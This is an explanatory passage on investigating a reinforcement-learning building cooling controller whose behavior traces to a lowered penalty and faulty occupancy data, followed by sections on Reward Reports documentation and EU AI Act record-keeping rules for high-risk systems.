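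The investigator first tries to reproduce the behavior by running the saved policy on the logged states from those mornings, with the same software and input scaling. On 11 mornings, the policy leaves the chillers off, as happened in the building. On the other three, it outputs a command to pre-cool. The mismatch could mean that the operator installed a different version of the policy, or that something changed the command on its way to the chillers.

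Next, the investigator rules out overrides and sensor faults. The command log shows that a technician had locked the chillers overnight on the three mismatched mornings, so those mornings provide no evidence about training. For the other 11, the investigator compares the logged temperatures with a second set of sensors and finds small errors. The policy still leaves the chillers off when given the corrected values, so the decision came from the policy.

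The investigator then audits the reward. Running the reward code on the training log reproduces the stored rewards, but the code's history shows that a developer reduced the penalty for a hot morning from 4 points to 3 at round 300. The extra energy for pre-cooling reduces the reward by only 2.5 points, so pre-cooling should still have been worthwhile.

The second problem is faulty occupancy data. At round 600, the developers added 30 hot days to the pool. On all of them, the occupancy counter read zero until ten, although door-badge records show that people arrived at eight. The reward penalizes heat only when the counter registers people, so the learner received no penalty for heat before ten on those days. The counter correctly reads zero at 5 a.m. every day, so the controller couldn't tell the faulty days from the others when it decided whether to pre-cool.

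The faulty days make up a third of the hot days in the pool, so pre-cooling now avoids an average penalty of 2 points (two thirds of 3), less than the 2.5 points deducted for its energy use. With the old penalty of 4, it would have avoided about 2.7 points and remained worthwhile. The behavior therefore seems to have needed both the faulty days and the lower penalty, but the learner may not have responded as this calculation predicts.

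To find out when the behavior changed, the investigator tests checkpoints on a fixed set of simulated hot mornings. It is safer to start with checkpoints spread over the whole run than to search by repeatedly halving the interval, because halving works only if the behavior changed once, and a behavior may appear and vanish more than once.

| Checkpoints tested, every 50 rounds | Pre-cools on hot mornings? |
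|---|---|
| 50 | No |
| 100 to 450 | Yes |
| 500 and 550 | No |
| 600 to 700 | Yes |
| 750 to 1,000 | No |

An investigator who tested only rounds 100 and 1,000 and then halved the interval would try round 550, find no pre-cooling, and search the earlier half. The search would end between rounds 450 and 500, before the developers added the faulty days, and would wrongly seem to rule out those days as the cause. With the full table, the investigator searches between rounds 700 and 750 and needs about six more tests to find that the controller stopped pre-cooling for the final time at round 712. The first stop may have been noise, since the lower penalty left pre-cooling only half a point better than waiting. Even the full table could miss a change that lasted fewer than 50 rounds.

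The test should use many mornings and measure the probability of pre-cooling, not just whether it happens. When Nagarajan and colleagues tested their deterministic learner from a single starting position, its score jumped sharply between evaluations, and they saw similar jumps from all 100 positions they tried. A test on a single morning could therefore show pre-cooling appearing and vanishing many times even though the controller's general tendency had hardly changed.

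Next, the investigator scores the episodes from the rounds just before 712 by their effect on the probability of pre-cooling. Of the 20 that lowered it most, 15 come from the faulty days. Ranking by gradient size alone puts 7 episodes from those days in the top 20, about as many as choosing hot days at random would. This supports the suspicion about the counter. If the top episodes had come mostly from other days, the investigator would have had another explanation to test.

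The last step is to remove the suspected cause and retrain. The investigator restarts from round 600, just before the faulty days entered the pool, and lets each learner collect new data. Every version needs several seeds, and eight runs of each might give these results:

| Version retrained from round 600 | Runs that still pre-cool at round 1,000 |
|---|---|
| No change | 1 of 8 |
| Without the 30 faulty days | 7 of 8 |
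| Without 30 other hot days | 0 of 8 |
| Faulty days kept, occupancy corrected from badge records | 8 of 8 |
| Faulty days kept, penalty restored to 4 points | 6 of 8 |

If removing the faulty days made no difference, a gap as large as the one between the first two rows would occur only about one time in 100. The last row supports the arithmetic, because the same faulty days did much less harm with the old penalty. Correcting the occupancy is the best repair because training still includes the weather from those 30 hot days. Restoring the penalty instead would leave false rewards in the pool, where they could affect other decisions.

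If the controller had learned in the building itself, the investigator could still use the logs for every step before the last one, retraining. Without a good simulator of the building, the retraining would have to use a frozen log.

### Reward Reports

The cooling investigation depended on knowing that someone had changed the penalty at round 300 and the pool at round 600. Software history may show what changed, but often not why. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document that records both. An earlier white paper, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), described such reports as documentation written in advance. The later paper recommends that developers keep updating them after deployment, because a system that learns from its own operation soon differs from any description written before it started.

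The six sections of a Reward Report cover basic details, what the system optimizes and why, the people and institutions it affects, its implementation, its evaluation and its maintenance. Several of the questions would help an investigator directly. Developers have to explain how they chose the scale of each reward term, how they measure the term, and when that measurement is valid. In the cooling example, answering the last question might have led someone to check the occupancy counter.

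Developers also list oversight metrics, which they monitor but leave out of the reward. These could include the number of complaints about hot rooms. Other questions cover known cases of reward hacking, whether the software filters or discards data, whether data sources have changed, and which implementation details, such as input scaling or a fixed curriculum, have a surprisingly strong effect.

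The maintenance section sets a schedule for reviews and lists events that trigger an extra review, such as a metric crossing a safety limit. It also includes a changelog, which Gilbert and colleagues regard as the main difference from other machine-learning documentation.

They support the format with worked examples, including a chatbot and a traffic-control project, but don't test whether it helps people find faults. A report also can't replace the data. It might record that the developers added 30 days to the pool, but an investigator would still need the data from those days to discover that the counter had failed.

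### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires some record-keeping for "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, these include AI systems intended as safety components in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

A July 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), narrowed the meaning of "safety component". The term now excludes systems used solely for aspects of performance, efficiency, automation or convenience unrelated to safety, but a system still counts if its failure would endanger health and safety.

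The office cooling controller would probably fall outside these rules, because it saves energy in one building and the list does not mention cooling. A controller that reroutes power to prevent overloads is much more likely to be covered. A traffic controller is harder to classify if separate equipment prevents conflicting green lights, since its mistakes might then cause only delays. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary of the Commission's draft guidelines by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, describes the conditions as a narrow gateway and says a system must meet all of them.

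For systems that qualify as high-risk, the Act treats operating logs and training documentation separately. *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers operating logs and requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system after its release. The article sets minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems, and doesn't mention rewards, training batches or checkpoints.

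aai-institute's *Record-keeping* guide reads more into it, and links the article to identifiers for the training dataset and the training run. Such identifiers would be useful, but the text doesn't explicitly require them. Operating logs can also leave out what people did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, model versions and errors miss failures in delegation and human oversight. In the cooling example, a log like that might have missed the technician's lock on the chillers.

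Articles 10 and 11 and Annex IV cover training. Article 10 requires suitable management of training, validation and testing datasets, including how the developer collected the data and where it came from. It applies "whenever such data sets are used", which leaves some doubt about whether it covers a PPO controller that generates its records in a simulator and discards them after each round.

Article 11 requires technical documentation before a system goes on the market, and according to DATUREX's *Art. 11 AI Act* page, it must also be kept up to date. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the required contents, which include what the system is "designed to optimise for", the training methods, the origin and cleaning of the data, software versions, signed test reports, and relevant changes over the system's lifetime. A developer would have to describe the reward and probably the change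 in the penalty.

Annex IV of the EU AI Act requires a general description of the training data, but not individual records, batch contents, seeds or checkpoints. A developer could comply and still have too little data for any of the attribution methods. Smaller companies are also allowed to submit simplified documentation.

None of these duties applies yet. The amendment that postponed them entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 for the group that includes critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products under EU safety law, such as lifts. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, and the amended article doesn't specify whether regular retraining counts as such a change. Systems intended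 for public authorities, which would include a city's traffic signals if they qualify as high-risk, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.
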